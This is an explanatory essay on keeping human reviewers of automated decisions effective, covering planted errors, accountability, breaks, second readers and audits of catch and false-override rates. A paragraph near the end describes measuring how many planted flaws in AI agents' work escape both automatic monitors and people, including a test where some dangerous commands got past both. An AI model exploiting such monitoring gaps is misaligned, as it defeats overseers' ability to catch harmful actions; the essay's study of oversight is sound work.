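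Experiments with people have had mixed but fairly encouraging results. In a 2024 randomised trial, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. In another 2024 study, Dongping Zhang and colleagues asked people to label images. On ordinary images, conformal lists worked no better than showing the most likely label or labels, but they helped with images unlike those in the model's training data, especially when the lists were short.

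In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 always gave radiologists five diagnoses, so the length of the list didn't show how uncertain the model was. The radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often as they followed a wrong short answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. A conformal list could have the same effect in the 10% of cases where it omits the right answer and the reviewer has to look beyond it to correct the tool.

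Some systems don't let reviewers choose an answer outside the list the AI suggests. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested such lists, called prediction sets, with 2,751 people and found that they did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could choose any answer. The restriction stops people from rejecting a list that contains the right answer and guessing wrong. But their accuracy can't exceed the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer, because a reviewer who notices that the right diagnosis is missing can't enter it.

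## Keeping reviewers able and willing to disagree

Staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, had the formal power to overrule its results. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that management told them to put throughput ahead of accuracy, so in practice they did little to protect claimants. Given those instructions, a clearer screen would not have helped much.

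Researchers have tested several measures employers could take, including planted errors, accountability, breaks and second readers. Most tests involved baggage screeners, pilots or students, and few involved people reviewing an AI tool's recommendations. Regular practice without the tool and monitoring of review times are still mostly proposals.

### Planted errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Catch trials counteract this effect by making errors seem more common to reviewers than they are.

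Suppose a tool makes one error in 200 cases, and an agency wants its reviewers to meet an error in one case in 20. If it adds *p* planted errors, then

(1 + p)/(200 + p) = 1/20

which gives a *p* of about 9.5. With ten planted errors, reviewers see 11 errors in 210 cases. If each review takes ten minutes, the planted cases add 100 minutes to the 33 hours that the real ones take, or 5%. Somebody also has to prepare the planted errors and go through the missed ones with the reviewers.

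More frequent errors can make a full check worth the effort. In an example in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, so a reviewer would do one if they found errors in one draft in 20, but not in one in 200. This assumes that reviewers care as much about missing a planted error as a real one. The paper tested its theory on an AI reviewer, not on people, and the AI did check more as the error rate rose.

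Greater suspicion also leads to more false overrides. If the planted errors raised the catch rate from 50% to 70%, reviewers would catch one more real error in every 1,000 cases. But if they also raised the false-override rate by one percentage point, reviewers would wrongly override about ten more correct recommendations. Planting errors would then be justified only if a missed error did at least ten times as much harm as a needless override, which is plausible for a bomb in a suitcase but not for most benefit claims.

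### What airports have learned

Many airports use catch trials to test their baggage screeners. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software planted it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image.

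Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in the planted-image score. But screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items, so an employer should not take a score of 90% to mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

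Scoring one person fairly takes many trials. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If an office planted one error for every 20 real cases and each review took ten minutes, a reviewer would need more than four months of full-time work to see 214 planted errors.

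Planted images can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged that 34% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

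The airport records do not show whether planted threats make screeners more alert, because there was no comparison group without them. They also lack a false-alarm rate, because the system recorded only the total number of rejections, and screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid.

### Whether planting errors improves detection

Laboratory experiments suggest that planting can work for errors that resemble the planted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, of which only 10% contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 screens with feedback. For about half of the students, every added screen contained a T, and for the others, half of the added screens did. False alarms stayed at about 2%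 or less.

In the next experiment, participants looked for both Ts and Os. Planting more of one letter shifted the benefit toward that letter. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned what to look for and were not searching more of the screen. If Nevada's agency planted wrong citations in drafted rulings, its referees would probably get better at checking citations, but they might still overlook a missing document. The agency could also plant only the kinds of errors it already knew about.

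Planted errors also take time that reviewers could use in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used volunteers and artificial images to compare catch trials, which are images with planted targets, with double reading, in which two people examine every image. In the catch-trial arrangement, one person examined each image and the time saved went to catch trials, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With more realistic images, the catch trials increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe had hoped to proceed to a clinical trial but advised against one. Only 14 people did the initial searches in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

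### Clean records and honest tests

A planted error must never become a real decision. If a benefits officer accepts a planted recommendation to stop a payment, the software has to hold the case, notify the officer and show the genuine recommendation for review. The agency also has to keep planted recommendations out of claimants' files, its accuracy statistics and any data it uses to retrain the tool.

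The tests can also distort reviewers' view of the tool. In the example with one real error in 200 cases, planting errors makes the tool seem to err about ten times as often as it does, so reviewers who judge it by experience would defer to it too rarely. The agency could tell reviewers the real error rate and disclose that some errors are planted, without saying where. Chen and Howe told their participants about the catch trials because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

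In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers whose scores affect their careers have a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Planting errors only in training avoids most of these problems. According to the EDPS, research has found that exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias.

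### Answering for the decision

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias (blind reliance on automation) when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. Careful people may simply feel more accountable, so this does not prove that an employer can produce the same effect with a rule.

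Some rules make agreeing with a system easier than overriding it. Spanish police must justify overriding the system but not agreeing with it, so an officer with a mild doubt can save time by dropping it. The EDPS adds that people may avoid overriding a system for fear that its recommendation will turn out to be right.

A rule like this can still help. Most of the bail judges who overrode their tool made decisions less accurate by doing so, and having to write down a reason might have stopped the weakest overrides. But the rule also discourages good overrides, and the agency never finds out about the ones it prevented.

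An agency could ask reviewers to explain a random sample of all their decisions instead of every override. If reviewers override 4% of 10,000 recommendations, explaining every override takes 400 explanations. Sampling one decision in 25 also takes 400, but about 384 of them would explain why a reviewer agreed. Reviewers would then have to be ready to justify agreeing as well as overriding. This would need testing, since people can write a plausible reason for accepting a recommendation they never checked.

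Accountability to an employer may not protect the people affected by a decision. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a recommendation not harm a reviewer's career where managers also measure throughput. Managers could, for example, exclude time spent on overrides from productivity targets.

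### Blame without power

The researcher Madeleine Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems but have little control over them can take the blame for failures, which protects the technology and its makers. She calls these people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh see the same danger for people who have to supervise AI agents without enough authority or resources.

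People may accept such blame. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, 274 participants steered a drone through ten emergencies. There were six possible actions, but software left some groups with only four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. An organisation could therefore make reviewers feel responsible by giving them a choice that makes no difference, and *Don't blame me* warns designers against this.

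After a failure, the EDPS would have investigators look at the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming the reviewer. They could also give the same file to several other reviewers without telling them what happened. If most of them also accept the recommendation, the cause probably lies in the file, the display or the time allowed.

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to the records of an incident, arrange an independent review and give staff a clear way to report failures. They base these recommendations on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and have not tested whether following them reduces errors. These measures would at least make it harder to blame reviewers for missing something the records show they could not have known.

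### Time and breaks

The time a proper review takes sets the simplest limit on caseload. If it takes ten minutes, a reviewer can handle at most 42 files in seven hours, and fewer if they also answer calls or write decisions. An agency that assigns 80 files for those seven hours is accepting that at least 38 will not get a proper review.

*Counting the Bandages* gives a rough idea of how many errors shorter reviews can miss. Its AI reviewer caught every planted error when it could look up nine figures in a draft, 48% when it could look up three, and 32% when it could look up one. People may lose accuracy at a different rate, but an agency could measure this by varying the time it gives reviewers for a set of test files.

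The evidence for breaks is less consistent. European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, according to a newsletter from a Swiss centre for aviation security research (CASRA, 2023). Another issue (CASRA, 2018) describes a study of planted threat images in which performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found no decline over a simulated 60-minute session, whether or not screeners took ten-minute breaks. The breaks did make screeners feel less distressed.

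In a later trial with screeners who worked away from the checkpoint, sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if people could stop when their concentration faded. This supports letting office reviewers choose when to pause more than it supports a fixed 20-minute rule. But office reviewers do different work, reading files and weighing arguments, so the screening results are only an indication.

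### Feedback and practice

Experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that learning the right answers helps people judge an adviser. It may also affect whether reviewers think their work is worth doing. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as the tutors reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their comments changed anything.

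The researchers added filters for choosing conversations and a way to share them with other tutors. Both helped, but the tutors were still unsure whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for missing information about results. Eight people on one course are a small basis for a general rule, but a benefits officer who never hears about appeals is in a similar position.

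An agency could tell reviewers the results of accepted recommendations as well as overrides, so that they do not hear only about the cases where they disagreed. The EDPS would also collect complaints and reports from the people affected. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that reviewers' expertise depends on contact with colleagues, developers and those people. A tool that gives confident answers may give staff less reason to ask a colleague. The argument is sociological, and Banks does not test it in an office.

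Practice without the tool should slow the loss of skill, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular unaided work and rotation between tasks with and without AI. It is unclear how much practice would be enough. Practicing on live cases leads to more errors when the tool is more accurate than the reviewer. If a doctor is right 85% of the time and the tool 95%, deciding 50 cases without the tool leads to five more errors on average. Practicing on closed cases with known outcomes avoids those errors and allows immediate feedback, though it takes time away from current work.

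### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, where the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, from a parallel check, where both decide separately. A sequential check is easier to fit into an office's workflow, but the first decision can sway the second reviewer.

The usual objection to adding a second reviewer is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work. Suppose one reviewer catches half of a tool's errors. Two who are equally good and miss errors independently of each other would together catch 75%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, they would together catch 51%, so paying for the second reviewer would achieve almost nothing. If both always miss the same errors, the second would add nothing even if both worked hard.

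Experiments give the objection some support. In another study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events their aid did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Searching in pairs also did not help Wolfe's participants find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. But results on this point are mixed, and Becker and colleagues cite a study in which double reading did help.

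Parallel checks seem the better choice where errors are serious, because each reviewer has to reach a conclusion without knowing the other's. The agency can send disagreements to a third person, as breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria does. It can limit the extra work by giving a second review only to high-stakes cases and a random sample of others. But both reviewers may still make the same mistake if they see the same wrong recommendation first.

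### Estimating the two rates

Planting errors in an AI system's recommendations can show both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct recommendations. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They noticed 29% of the smallest alterations and 55% of the largest. At the overall rates of 44% and 10%, review would improve accuracy only if the tool was right less than about 81% of the time, even if every justified disagreement led to a correct answer.

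An audit of real cases can be done without introducing artificial errors. Suppose reviewers accept 9,600 of a tool's recommendations and override 400. Auditors take a random sample from each group and decide the cases themselves, without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision.

| Reviewer's decision | Cases | Cases audited | Tool wrong in the audit | Estimated tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
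| Accepted | 9,600 | 960 | 34 | 340 |
| Overridden | 400 | 100 | 40 | 160 |

The tool made an estimated 500 errors, and reviewers overrode 160 of them, a catch rate of 32%. They also overrode 240 of its 9,500 correct recommendations, a false-override rate of 2.5%. When a tool is 95% accurate, review lowers accuracy unless the catch rate is at least 19 times the false-override rate. Here it is only about 13 times, so these reviewers are lowering accuracy.

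The audit would take 177 hours at ten minutes per case. Its estimate of the catch rate is fairly rough, because chance in the sample of accepted cases alone means the true rate could be from about 26% to 41%. Auditors may also make the same errors as the tool if they work from the same incomplete record, which would make the catch rate look too high. Giving them new evidence in some cases, such as an interview with the neighbours, would show how often this happens.

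Using only the outcomes that reach the agency would be cheaper, but it can badly misstate the share of a tool's errors that officers catch. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 claimants for fraud. Officers clear 30 and stop payments to the other 70, seven of whom appeal successfully. If the agency knows only about the 30 correct overrides and the seven successful appeals, it will calculate a catch rate of 81% (30/37) instead of the true 30%.

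Bail courts also lack outcomes for the defendants they detain. More records of the same kind would not fix the bias, so the agency needs to investigate a random sample of the cases without outcomes, or find a comparison like the one Angelova and colleagues based on the random assignment of judges.

Sampling also leaves most people's cases without a second review, and the EDPS points out that it may find harm only after it has happened. The briefing recommends auditing risky and low-confidence cases more often and covering different groups of people. If an agency audits some groups more heavily, it has to weight the results, as the table does by scaling up each sample separately.

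### Failures that no single reviewer sees

Some errors become visible only when somebody combines many reviewers' cases. Suppose an update raises a tool's error rate on one type of claim from 2% to 20%, and fifty officers each see four of these claims a month. An officer has a 41% chance of seeing no errors in a given month (0.8^4), and one or two errors would not look like a pattern. Across the office, however, the tool's errors rise from about four a month to about 40.

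The agency might notice the problem before it knows which recommendations are wrong. If officers catch half of the errors and override 2.5% of correct recommendations, overrides on these claims would rise from about seven a month to 24. This rise might not show in the office's total override rate, so the agency should track overrides by type of claim, office and version of the tool.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether overrides decline as a shift goes on, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are indirect. A reviewer may become faster through experience, so an employer should check a sample of decisions before concluding that someone has stopped paying attention.

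*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a more direct measure for companies that let AI agents do their work. These companies would plant flaws throughout the agents' work and report the share that neither automatic monitors nor people catch. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, about 10% (110 of 1,053) got past both the automatic check and the human testers. Companies would also measure how long it takes to flag an action, review it and repair any damage, since catching an error a week later may be too late.

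An agency can't use override patterns to find errors that every reviewer accepts, or errors in cases that no reviewer sees, such as the seriously ill patients whom the health-cost tool scored too low. To find these errors, it has to compare the tool's output with a separate measure of what matters, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the tool's scores with patients' illnesses.
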